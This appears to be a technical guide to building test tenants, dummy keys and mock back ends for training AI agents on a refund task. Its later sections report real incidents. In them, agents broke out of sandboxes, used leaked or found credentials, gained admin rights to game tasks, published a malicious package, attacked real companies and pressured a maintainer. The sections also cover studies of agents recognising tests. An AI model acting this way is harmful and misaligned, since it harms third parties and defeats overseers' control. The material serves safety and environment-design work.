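| Dedicated GitHub organisation | Until someone deletes it | 5,000 requests an hour for each personal account | None: notifications and public pages are real |

A scratch org is a temporary copy of Salesforce, the customer-management software, for developers to test on. Salesforce lists scratch org quotas in *Supported Scratch Org Editions and Allocations* and their lifetime in *Create Scratch Orgs*. Stripe lists its request limits in *Rate limits*.

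Stripe's test mode simulates payments, so a wrong refund does no harm. But test GitHub organisations and cloud accounts are ordinary live accounts that hold nothing valuable, so the builder has to supply most of the isolation.

In the large clouds, a budget normally triggers an alert but doesn't cap spending, and charges can take hours to appear. If an agent starts 100 machines at $3 an hour each and the alert comes eight hours later, the bill is already $2,400. A quota on the number and size of machines works better because the provider checks it before starting each machine. The builder can also add a policy that denies access to every service the task doesn't need.

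### The life cycle of a tenant

Each refund rollout takes a tenant through eight steps:

1. **Create.** A program outside the sandbox creates a tenant, or takes an idle one from a pool, and blocks outgoing messages before loading any data.
2. **Fill.** It adds an invented customer with three charges, one of them a duplicate, and opens her ticket. It saves the identifier of every record it makes.
3. **Issue keys.** The agent gets credentials with the scopes and caps described earlier. The checker gets a separate read-only key.
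4. **Run.** The agent works on the ticket.
5. **Score.** The platform stops the agent so that nothing changes during the check. The checker then confirms that the duplicate has one refund, the other charges have none and the ticket is closed.
6. **Revoke.** The program cancels the agent's keys and any others that the agent managed to create.
7. **Reset.** It returns the tenant to its starting state.
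8. **Verify.** It compares the tenant with a saved description of that state before returning it to the pool.

The checker should look up each charge by its saved identifier. Stripe warns that new or changed objects may not appear in search results immediately, so a checker that searches for the refund could miss it and fail a correct rollout. The agent may also search for its own refund, find nothing and issue another. Agents should practise with this delay because the real service has it, but the program that fills the tenant should wait until the three original charges appear in search.

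Undoing the agent's last action isn't enough to reset a payments tenant, because a completed refund is hard to reverse even when the money isn't real. The program can instead create a new customer with new charges for each rollout and leave the old ones in place, but these accumulate, and an agent that lists recent charges will find hundreds from earlier rollouts. Stripe can delete all the test data in a tenant, but the documented method uses its website, makes the tenant unusable during the deletion, and doesn't remove the meters used for usage-based billing.

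A check that only counts customers and charges would miss other leftovers. Stripe warns that a test card's state can carry over from one test to the next, and recommends a different card for each independent scenario. The agent may also have added a user, an API key or an automatic message to an outside address.

Deletion can also lag behind the request. Cua, a company that rents out sandboxes, advises users in its documentation page *Expire pools and claims* to confirm that a resource is gone after its expiry and not to treat the deadline as proof. A tenant that fails verification should stay out of the pool until someone repairs or replaces it.

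Without verification, small reset errors accumulate. In a pool of 1,500 tenants, each serves about 213 of the 320,000 refund rollouts. If 0.5% of resets leave behind something that later resets don't remove, the chance that a given tenant is contaminated by the end is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{213} \approx 0.66$$

About two thirds of the tenants in the pool would then differ from the starting state. Because the 16 rollouts in a group use different tenants, some of the differences in their scores would come from the tenants rather than the agent.

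### How many tenants a run needs

The calculation is the same as for live tokens, except that each refund rollout occupies its tenant for 15 minutes of work and three minutes of reset:

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{15+3}{60} = 1{,}500$$

At any moment, 1,250 tenants are hosting a rollout and 250 are resetting. A pool of exactly 1,500 leaves no spare tenants for when rollouts run slow, so the builder should add some. If a job pauses for three hours, its half-finished refunds and tickets stay in its 1,250 tenants, and no other job can use those tenants.

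If the provider allows only 100 tenants, which is the limit on active scratch orgs in Salesforce's two largest editions, they can serve 333 rollouts an hour. The run would then take 960 hours, or 40 days, instead of 64 hours. That is longer than a scratch org can last, since each expires after 30 days at most. Salesforce allows active partners 150 scratch orgs, which would shorten the run to about 27 days. Cutting the reset from three minutes to one would help much less, because with 100 tenants the run would still take more than 35 days.

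Creating a new tenant for every rollout would avoid the reset but hit a different quota. At the limit of 200 new scratch orgs a day, 320,000 rollouts would take 1,600 days.

Stripe's *Create claimable sandboxes for your app-building platform's users* describes a way to create tenants from code. An approved app can create up to 50 an hour and 5,000 in 30 days, and each lasts 60 days unless a user claims it. At that rate, a builder could create a pool of 1,500 in 30 hours and reuse it for the whole run. But Stripe designed the feature for platforms that build shops for their users, who then take over the tenant, so a builder who wants it for training should ask Stripe first. Stripe's *sandbox*, a page for its command-line tool, describes another temporary kind that needs no Stripe account and lasts seven days. Each request requires solving a computational puzzle, presumably to discourage bulk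 creation.

Other providers allow far fewer. Intuit's *Sandbox FAQ* limits developers of its accounting software to ten test companies.

The builder can also put several rollouts in one tenant. With 100 tenants, each would hold 15 rollouts, and each rollout would have its own customer and ticket. The relay in front of the service then has to hide the other 14 customers from each agent. Otherwise an agent could refund another customer's charge or leave notes in a customer record, as OpenAI's agents did on their package service. Account-wide figures such as the balance would still change for reasons the agent can't see.

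Rollouts that share a tenant also share its rate limit. If all 5,000 rollouts an hour used one Stripe tenant, with its limit of 25 requests a second, each could make an average of 18 requests, including those that add test data and check the result. That may be enough for a careful refund agent, but the relay should cap each rollout's request rate and retry any request that the service refuses only because of the shared limit.

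For the refund task, the mix of mock and tenant rollouts recommended earlier fits within the quota. In 64 hours, 100 tenants can serve about 21,300 rollouts, or one in 15. All 16 rollouts in a group should use the same kind of service. If eight used a tenant and eight used the mock, GRPO would partly reward the agent for being assigned the easier service.

### Effects that leave a tenant

The benchmark MCPMark tests agents on real services. Its GitHub tasks start from copies of real open-source projects, including issues and comments that mention users by name. In late 2025, its developers learned that when people running the benchmark made their copies public, GitHub notified the original authors. According to the instructions in Klavis AI's *MCPMark*, a copy of the project's code, the developers then added a random suffix to every username and a check that blocks loading the copies into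 a public repository.

Loading the data triggered the notifications before any agent had acted, so the builder should apply the blocking settings first. Stripe's claimable tenants can also send unwanted email. When a tenant is created, Stripe emails an onboarding link to the address given for the user, and it emails a reminder a week before the tenant expires. Creating 1,500 tenants with invented addresses could send 3,000 emails to people who own those addresses.

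| Effect | Setting that blocks it |
|---|---|
| Email to real addresses | Salesforce: set Deliverability to "No access". Stripe: automatic customer email is off in test tenants; keep the agent off the website, where it could send receipts by hand |
| Webhooks | Remove all outside addresses, and give the agent's key no permission to add any |
| Public posts | GitHub: make every repository private, and stop members from creating public ones or changing visibility |
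| Invitations | Make the agent's account an ordinary member, and let only owners invite people |
| Charges | Stripe: issue only test keys. Cloud: set low quotas and deny unneeded services |

Salesforce's email setting has three levels. According to Apex Hours' *Understanding Email Deliverability Settings in Salesforce*, even the strictest level, "No access", allows password reset emails, and new sandboxes (Salesforce's longer-lived test copies) start on the middle level, which allows system email. According to flair's *How to enable automatic updates for sandbox*, new orgs of other kinds start with all email allowed, so the builder should check the setting on every scratch org. Invented customers should also have addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for examples, so that any email sent to them by mistake reaches no one.

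A webhook is a message that a service sends automatically to a chosen web address when something happens, such as a refund. The sandbox's firewall can't stop it, because the message comes from the provider's servers. If the builder copied the live account's settings into the tenant, a refund made during training might send the company's warehouse a notice to expect a returned parcel. An agent that can register its own webhook can use it to send data out of the tenant.

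### Copied customer data and the provider's terms

Copying the live database into a test tenant saves the work of inventing customers, but stray emails can then reach real people, and real complaints end up in the training records. Replacing the name and address fields isn't enough, since customers also write their names and phone numbers in the text of tickets. MCPMark's copies caused trouble even though they contained only public data.

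Agents may also give the data away. In *CRMArena-Pro*, a benchmark from Salesforce researchers, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) asked agents for other customers' contact details, internal figures and confidential company rules. The models almost never refused unless their instructions told them to, and those instructions often made them worse at their ordinary tasks. Newer models may do better, but using invented customers in the test tenant removes the risk of exposing real customers' data.

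To create realistic test data, the same researchers took the structure of Salesforce's own databases, had a language model write the records, and varied 21 hidden factors to make the simulated companies less uniform. They then removed duplicates and checked each record's format and plausibility. About two thirds of the professionals who tried the business-to-business version rated it realistic or highly realistic, compared with 62.3% for the consumer version.

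Providers also restrict how customers may test. Stripe's services agreement prohibits testing in live mode with real payment details, which rules out a live training run that charges employees' own cards. Stripe also discourages load tests in its test tenants, because their limits are lower and their response times unrealistic. It recommends load testing against a mock of its API that waits as long as real calls take. A refund run's 64 hours of steady automated traffic looks much like a load test to Stripe, though it isn't quite one. Requests for a large increase in the limits need at least six weeks' notice.

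The older instructions in EvalSys' *MCPMark* recommend pooling GitHub tokens from multiple accounts to cope with rate limits. At MCPMark's average of 17.4 tool calls per task, 5,000 rollouts an hour would send about 87,000 requests and use the allowance of 18 personal accounts. GitHub's terms have long forbidden sharing tokens to exceed its rate limits, so a builder should get permission before pooling them at the scale of a training run. The builder should also ask any provider whether it allows programs to create accounts and whether its service's responses may be used to train a model.

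### How published benchmarks provide accounts

Benchmarks have used test tenants for longer than training runs have, and their designs are public. But benchmarks measure finished agents, so they need far fewer attempts than training runs do. Testing one model four times on each of MCPMark's 127 tasks takes 508 attempts, which the refund run completes in about six minutes.

CRMArena-Pro uses two Salesforce orgs, one with 29,101 invented records and the other with 54,569. The agents' two tools can only query the orgs, so all 4,280 questions can use the same two orgs without a reset. The refund agent can't share a tenant as easily because it has to change records.

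WorkArena gives agents browser tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for IT requests and similar office work. Its agents therefore log in to the real product through its website, as an employee would. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues count the environment of the later version, WorkArena++, as realistic but note that its agents can't ask the user follow-up questions.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives agents write access and uses a cycle much like the one above, in which each task starts from a prepared state, a script checks the result and the system then resets the environment. For GitHub, the user creates a separate organisation for the tests. For Notion, a note-taking and database service, the original pages and the agent's working copies have separate keys, so an agent that ruins its copy can't damage the template. In the version published at the ICLR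 conference in 2026, Wu and colleagues defend using real services by arguing that research imitations don't reproduce how production systems keep track of changes. In January 2026, the developers locked the versions of the programs that connect agents to GitHub and Notion, after a new Notion release turned out to be full of bugs.

In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the PostgreSQL tasks, which ran locally, but only 48% of the GitHub tasks and 42% of the Notion tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that rate limits and restricted access kept the remote services out of training data. The tasks also differed between services, so the gap is only weak evidence for using scarce tenant time on the services that are hardest to imitate.

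*CRMWeaver* (2025) used CRMArena-Pro for reinforcement learning, with 16 rollouts per task. To keep training stable, its developers ran structured queries against a local copy of the database, which Salesforce's researchers had published, and sent only keyword searches to the live Salesforce API. Keyword search is harder to copy because the results depend on how Salesforce indexes and matches text.

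## Building dummy keys and mock back ends

Most refund rollouts have to run on a mock back end, because 100 test tenants can serve only about one in 15 of them. The agent still needs a payments key, so the builder gives it a dummy key, a fake credential that only the mock accepts. Unlike a placeholder key, a dummy key doesn't stand in for a real secret.

### Why the key and the mock work as a pair

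A dummy key has the same format as a real one, so the agent's software handles it normally. The mock back end has the key on record and accepts it. If a request goes to the real payments service by mistake, the service rejects the key with a 401 error and no money moves.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) includes a simulator that intercepts an agent's tool calls during tests. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, any tool that the developer leaves off the simulator's list runs for real. This makes it easy to call a live service by mistake. For example, if the developer lists the payment lookup but forgets the refund tool, the agent will send real refund requests. These fail if the tool uses a dummy key but succeed if it reads a real key stored on the host machine, so that machine shouldn't hold any real keys.

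The firewall should also block the real service's address, because the provider receives a request's contents even when it rejects the request, and some services answer certain requests without a key.

### Generating the keys

A program should make each key by adding random characters to the provider's usual prefix. The chance of producing someone's working key this way is negligible. Suppose a key has 24 random letters and digits, and the provider has a billion live keys. The expected number of matches among 320,000 dummy keys is

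$$\frac{320{,}000 \times 10^9}{62^{24}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-29}$$

Dummy keys written by people or language models are less safe. A person may paste in a working key to get the format right, and a language model may reproduce a key it memorised in training, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Example keys from documentation are also a poor choice, because models have probably seen them many times and some providers print a shared test key that works.

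The key can also identify its rollout. Four of the 24 characters are enough to encode the rollout number, and the training platform can calculate the other 20 from that number and its own secret. The mock verifies a key by repeating the calculation, and an agent can't work out another rollout's key without the secret. If a key turns up in a published transcript, the team can confirm that it is a dummy and find the rollout it came from. A secret scanner can use the same calculation to recognize dummy keys and avoid raising an alarm in every rollout.

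The prefix of a Stripe key shows whether the key is for test or live use. A dummy key with the live prefix looks more like what the agent will receive in deployment but is still harmless, because Stripe never issued it.

### Keeping out real keys and real names

A real key is far more likely to end up in a task because someone pasted it there than by chance. Before a run, the builder should scan everything the sandbox will contain, including database records, recorded solutions and the older layers of a container image, where deleted files can survive. The simplest rule is to reject the task if the scan finds any key-shaped string that the generator didn't make. Passwords have no fixed shape to search for, but the scanner can compare hashes (one-way fingerprints) of the company's real passwords with hashes of the strings in the task. Someone should also use a sample dummy key to send one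 harmless read request to the real service from outside the sandbox, and confirm that the service returns a 401 error.

Invented names also need checking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test whose invented target company shared its name with a real website's domain. A misconfiguration gave the sandbox internet access. In four runs, a Claude model had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records.

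In another test, an invented setup guide for employees included a step to install a Python package that didn't exist. The name was free on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the agent registered it and published malicious code under it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The next section discusses why agents treated real systems as part of the exercise.

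A search before the run could have found the company's domain, but it would not have revealed the problem with the package, which was that its name was unused and anyone could claim it. The builder has to own such a name or choose one that nobody can register.

| Invented item | Safer choice | What to check before each run |
|---|---|---|
| Company | A name that no business or website uses | Search again, since someone may have adopted it |
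| Domain or email address | A reserved ending such as .test, or a domain the builder owns | The registration hasn't lapsed |
| Software package | A name the builder has registered, on a private registry with no link to the public one | The public name still belongs to the builder |
| Phone number | A number from a range reserved for fiction | No tool can place real calls |

### What the mock must enforce

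For the credential to mean anything, the mock has to treat different keys differently. It handles each request in a fixed order:

1. It looks up the key. If the key is missing or unknown, it returns a 401.
2. It checks whether the key has expired or someone has revoked it. If so, it returns a 401 with a different message.
3. It compares the action with the key's scope and returns a 403 if the scope doesn't cover it.
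4. It checks the key's limits, such as the number of refunds left and the requests made in the past minute.
5. It applies the service's own rules. For example, the charge must exist in this rollout's data and must not already have a full refund.
6. It changes the records and the key's remaining allowance together, so that a crash can't save one without the other.

It logs every request, including those it refuses.

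If the mock checked a request's format before the key's scope, an agent that sent a malformed payout request would get a format error. It might then fix the format and retry, even though its key could never make a payout.

The refund agent might receive these replies:

| Request | Reply | Change to the records | Audit entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the $40 duplicate with a valid key | 200: refund succeeded, with its ID and amount | The charge becomes refunded; the key has one refund left | Rollout 48213, call 7: refund accepted |
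| Pay out $500 to the company's bank with the same key | 403: this key can't create payouts | None | Rollout 48213, call 8: payout refused, out of scope |
| Refund the $40 duplicate with an expired key | 401: this key has expired | None | Rollout 48214, call 7: refund refused, key expired |

A mock back end should return the same error codes and messages as the real provider, even where the provider departs from the usual standard. For instance, when a token can't see a private repository, GitHub often returns a 404 ("not found") rather than a 403 ("forbidden") to avoid revealing that the repository exists. An agent that has only seen 403s for access errors might conclude that someone had deleted the repository.

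The records must last for the whole rollout. After the refund, a lookup of the charge should show it as refunded, and a second refund should fail. The audit entries also give the checker exact evidence. Arora and colleagues explain that Uber's simulated support desk counts records before and after each episode to catch any that the agent shouldn't have created. Its scoring also penalises agents for calls that return errors. A builder who copies this should exempt errors that the task causes on purpose, or an agent that handles an expired key well will still lose marks.

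A task that teaches agents to handle expired keys shouldn't set the expiry by clock time, because the key would then expire only in slow rollouts. The mock back end can instead expire the key just before the first refund request in each of a group's 16 rollouts. The task also needs a legitimate way to get a new key, or agents can't complete it.

ADK's simulator can inject such errors without a full mock. A developer sets the error code, the arguments that trigger it and its probability. If the 16 rollouts don't share a random seed, some will get the error and others won't, so GRPO will compare attempts at tasks of different difficulty. The injected errors also depend on the current call rather than the key's history, so they can't enforce a limit of two refunds.

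### A mock that accepts every key

Suppose the mock ignores the key and answers every request. An agent that sends its ticket token to the payments service will still complete the refund and get full marks, even though the same request would fail in deployment. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, that attempt receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as one that used the right key.

An agent that has lost track of its key may try other strings it finds in the sandbox. If the mock back end accepts any string, training reinforces searching for credentials and using whatever the agent finds. In a company's real systems, the same search might find an administrator's key. The agent would also get no practice responding to 401 and 403 errors during training.

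A mock back end that accepts every key doesn't by itself push agents toward misuse. If careful and careless attempts succeed equally often, GRPO doesn't systematically favour either. The risk is greatest when carelessness raises the success rate, for example because careful agents run out of time looking for the right key.

A mock can also be too strict. If it rejects a key because of a stray space that the real service would ignore, agents lose marks for correct work. Running the same requests against the mock and a test tenant will expose such differences.

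### Code or a language model

Permission checks take little work to write in code, and they always give the same answer to the same request in the same state. A language model can imitate services that nobody has time to build, but it may accept an expired key in one rollout and reject it in the next.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks and tools, either in their coded environments or with GPT-5 simulating the tools' replies. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool use, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.8 before training, 65.9 after training in the coded environments and 52.5 after training with GPT-5's replies. The gap was much smaller for the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 70.2 with the coded environments and 67.7 with GPT-5's replies.

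Apple's researchers obtained better results from a language model by giving it more context. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, showed their simulator the task and the agent's earlier calls to the same app. A judge model rated 96.0% of 26,716 simulated replies as valid. But for 469 reads whose answer depended on an earlier write, the figure fell to 88.7%. If a rollout included ten such reads and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be

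$$0.887^{10} \approx 0.30$$

Lee and colleagues could tolerate some simulator errors because they used the simulator to write example transcripts, discarded those that a judge rejected, and trained other models to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reply from the simulator can directly change a rollout's score.

One comparison shows the value of a simulator that keeps state between calls. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on transcripts from a simulator that couldn't see earlier calls completed 58.7% of the standard tasks in *AppWorld*, a hand-coded test bed with nine everyday apps and about 100 invented users. The same model completed 74.5% when trained with the full simulator.

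For most tasks, it is probably best to have code handle keys, limits and records, and to have a language model write only free text, such as the customer's answers. Lee and colleagues' system already uses code to check each call's arguments before the language model sees it, and a key check could go in the same place.

Generated code still needs testing. Wang and colleagues traced 44% of the bugs in their environments to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. A request with no key is one such input, so a generated mock might crash on it or let it through.

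### How well synthetic training transfers

Four projects show how much agents can learn from invented services: Wang and colleagues' Agent World Model, Lyu and colleagues' SynthAgent, an Apple project earlier titled *Environment-free Synthetic Data Generation for API-Calling Agents*, and RandomWorld, which Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) present in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*.

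| Project | Size | What answers the agent's calls | Training method | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 environments with 35.1 tools each on average | Code with a database | Reinforcement learning | None: tasks start after login |
| Lyu and colleagues | 15,096 tasks with 4.1 tools each on average | A language model with a list of past replies | Reinforcement learning | None described; forbidden actions score 0 |
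| Lee and colleagues | 1,062 APIs in 65 apps | A language model that sees earlier calls | Imitation of 13,506 transcripts | The simulated user counts as logged in, though an app may still have a password login |
| Sullivan and colleagues | 12,000 tasks and 556 tools | Mostly code that returns random values of the right type | Reinforcement learning or imitation | Usernames and passwords for apps |

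To build an environment, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a scenario, ten tasks, a database, the tools and the checks, in that order. The average environment has 18.5 tables and nearly 2,000 lines of code. They trained on 526 environments and tested on three benchmarks that the environments weren't designed for. Besides the gain on BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers.

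Lyu and colleagues gave each task its own tools and left some details out of the instructions, so the agent had to ask a simulated user for them. Their 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.0% to 34.5% on an airline test, from 8.8% to 38.2% on a telecoms test and from 32.5% to 57.2% on a retail test. Part of the gain came from maths and search problems in the training mix, which alone raised the scores to 22.0%, 26.1% and 38.2% respectively. In the published version, Lyu and colleagues describe their small models as comparable to some larger ones in certain domains.

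Lee and colleagues report the largest gains. Training raised their 9-billion-parameter model's score on *AppWorld* from 25.2% to 74.5%, even though none of the test's apps appeared in the training data. Its score on office tasks that involve three apps rose from 46.4% to 60.0%.

When Lee and colleagues trained the same model on SynthAgent's data, its *AppWorld* score fell to 14.7%. They suggest this happened because SynthAgent's stored replies don't reflect changes the agent makes. But this isn't a fair test of SynthAgent as a whole, because they trained by imitation, while Lyu and colleagues designed SynthAgent's environments for reinforcement learning.

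These results are good evidence that skill with invented tools carries over to unfamiliar ones, but they provide almost none about credentials. Wang and colleagues removed login details from their databases, reasoning that people usually handle that step. On MCP-Universe, they left out the repository tasks that require a login to GitHub or Notion. In Lee and colleagues' example transcript, the agent logs in with an email address and password and receives an access token, but none of their simulator's six rules covers expiry or limited scopes. SynthAgent's forbidden actions, such as rebooting a system during a database repair, come closest to permissions, but SynthAgent enforces them through scoring, so the agent doesn't practise responding to a refusal.

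Each app in RandomWorld has a random username and password. The instructions sometimes include both, and otherwise the agent has to get the password from a password manager tool before it can log in. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.6% of new RandomWorld tasks with unfamiliar tools, up from 10.9%. That score covers whole tasks, so it doesn't measure logging in separately from other skills. Every password also gave full access to its app. None of the four projects measured whether agents respect a narrow scope or tested them on live accounts of their own.

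Wang and colleagues' training may have made one model less willing to stop. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of BFCLv3 that tests resistance to hallucination. The researchers suggest that their format reward was responsible, because it always encouraged tool use and penalised refusals. Scores for the two other model sizes barely changed, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to include tasks that an agent can pass only by stopping. In the refund task, the builder could sometimes issue a read-only payments key and give the agent full marks for reporting that the refund needs someone with more authority.

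Agents also benefit from training in varied environments. Training on only ten of Wang and colleagues' environments severely damaged performance, while 100 gave substantial gains and 526 gave more. Lee and colleagues raised the combined score from 62.5% to 67.7% by spreading the same amount of data over twelve domains instead of three. A run with 20,000 refund tasks on a single mock has many customers but only one style of key and error message. If the agent will later use other services, the builder should vary the styles of both keys and error messages.

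### Signs that a service is fake

A hurried builder might load each customer and their three charges at the start of the rollout. All the records would then have the same timestamp, and no customer would have earlier purchases. The customer IDs might count up from 1, and the key might be copied from a documentation page.

Agents notice details like these. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated crew's survival. In early trials, agents concluded that they were in a simulation because the sensor timestamps started at zero and the crew had placeholder names. One recognised the simulation program from its sensor names. After the researchers fixed these details, agents used words such as "simulation" in only three reports across 672 episodes, and they didn't claim to be in one in those reports. Agents may still have had suspicions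 that they didn't report.

One of the fixes made the simulated clock advance slightly with each tool call. *Trilemma* (2026), which tested how agents balance honesty against confidentiality and finishing a task, found that a clock like this was the main reason agents treated their surroundings as simulated. Many of them still treated the people and data as genuine, so an agent can notice that parts of its environment are artificial without suspecting a test.

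An agent can also recognise a test from clues outside the data. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation from the way it was running and what it knew of the institute's work. In an experiment with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, editing test scenarios made them only modestly more realistic to the model. According to *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, the remaining clues were in the scenarios' style and structure.

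It is less clear that noticing a test changes what agents do. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. Two other open models showed the same pattern. But obvious hazards could cause both suspicion and caution, and the researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model suspected a test and reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, but then guessed that it was supposed to pour the liquid and did so.

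Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program directly changed how realistic tests were by giving an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build the tests from. The tests' average win rate in realism comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated didn't change significantly. None of these experiments varied the credentials, so it's still unknown whether agents are more careless with an obviously fake key.

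It makes sense to remove the signs that a back end is fake when they take little effort to fix. The builder can run a year of invented purchases and refunds through the mock before saving its starting state, which gives every customer a history and keeps the dates, IDs and balances consistent. At the start of each rollout, a program can shift all the dates so that the latest charge is a day old. Adding a realistic delay of 200 milliseconds to each of the ten calls in a rollout would add about 178 sandbox-hours to the refund run, or 0.2% of its total.

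Realism can conflict with the checks on names. The researchers who simulated the crew replaced the placeholder names with those of living astronauts. That may be harmless in a closed simulation, but an agent with an email tool and a working connection could email the real person. Invented names that sound ordinary are safer for a refund task.

To find the remaining giveaways, the builder can ask another model to distinguish the mock's replies from a test tenant's. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used a similar detector for coding agents, on a mix of tool results in which about half were genuine and the rest were made up by a language model. If the detector judges 200 replies, half from each source, accuracy between about 43% and 57% is consistent with guessing. If accuracy is higher, the builder can use the detector's explanations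 to decide what to fix first.

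## What training teaches agents about using credentials

A mock back end and a dummy key prevent an agent from doing damage during training, but the agent keeps whatever habits the training rewards. Suppose the refund agent's payments key expires early, and the agent finds an administrator's dummy key in a configuration file and uses it to pay the customer. No money moves, but a checker that tests only the refund and the ticket gives the rollout a full score. The update then makes the agent more likely to look for a stronger key next time, including after deployment, when the key may be real.

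The evidence from 2026 that training can reinforce this sort of behaviour is fairly strong. There is weaker evidence that habits learned on fake services carry over to real ones, and most of it comes from tests of models that had already been trained.

### Rewarded overreach at OpenAI

On May 8, 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI was asked to complete a spreadsheet. The task referred to several files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because the sandbox blocked internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for another way to get the files, and eventually tried and failed to get online by breaking into the internal package service, one of the few tools it could reach.

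Four days later, another agent posted the request for a protein file that started the message board described earlier. The next day, a third agent, which did have web access, needed the same file. When ordinary searches failed, it tried a Hugging Face user's access token that someone had exposed online, although nobody had given it that token for the task.

Two agents received a positive reward after getting around the restrictions in their tasks, though neither the spreadsheet agent nor the one with the borrowed token is known to have been rewarded. One of the two had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that its "updated" time showed a particular value, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights on its machine and changed the time directly. The other had to recreate a software library without seeing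 it, but it obtained the original and copied it.

OpenAI then searched agents' written reasoning from past training for similar cases. In one of the runs that produced the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, agents probed beyond the task's bounds at a rate that rose over the part of training OpenAI charted. Failed tools and missing access made this probing more likely. Cheating in general also rose, though most of it was milder, such as finding answers on public websites.

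If reward reinforced the probing, the curve would be expected to rise, but the rise doesn't prove that reward was the cause. The model was also becoming more capable, and the search could find only what agents had written down. OpenAI also points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that agents had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. They then put the model in a simulated version of the Hugging Face incident, where it could get the answer only by attacking other systems and using a leaked service token to read a private dataset. Anthropic reported in September that the model attacked the simulated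 Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Eight ordinary Claude models, including the standard version of the same model, never did.

That is good evidence that rewarded cheating can spread to the misuse of credentials, although both the training and the test were artificial. OpenAI's incident involved a real target, but there was no comparison model. The research model that did most of the damage in July had been trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. On July 10, one of the agents running on it found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials for other agents to use.

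Broken tasks are not rare. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

### When agents treat real systems as simulated

An agent trained on mock services will often be right to think its environment is fake, but it would be dangerous for it to conclude the same about a real company's database.

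In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' real systems. They include the cases described earlier of the invented company that shared a real one's name and the malicious Python package. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and that their environment was a simulation, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In its first account, Anthropic called this arguably reasonable and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

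Anthropic took much of that back six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. The models had reason to think the systems were real. Researchers took each tool result from the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published the Python package and showed it, without context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as coming from real systems.

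The researchers also replayed the run from two points with stronger signs that the internet was real. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real 88% of the time with these signs, up from about 11%. The signs made no clear difference to how often it went ahead. A single line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

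Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the shared name, made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays from that run, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was several years old hardly changed this (67%). Telling the model that it lacked permission had a much larger effect. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, with nearly all of the remaining actions limited to reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

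Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a separate incident the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within its rules, but others took unsanctioned actions even with the correct instructions.

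Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run from just before the model submitted its code. They condensed its earlier work into a summary and added evidence, sometimes as a plain statement, that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. A simulator answered the model's calls, so nothing reached the internet. After about four edits to the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Attacks fell to 3 of 25 samples only after the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

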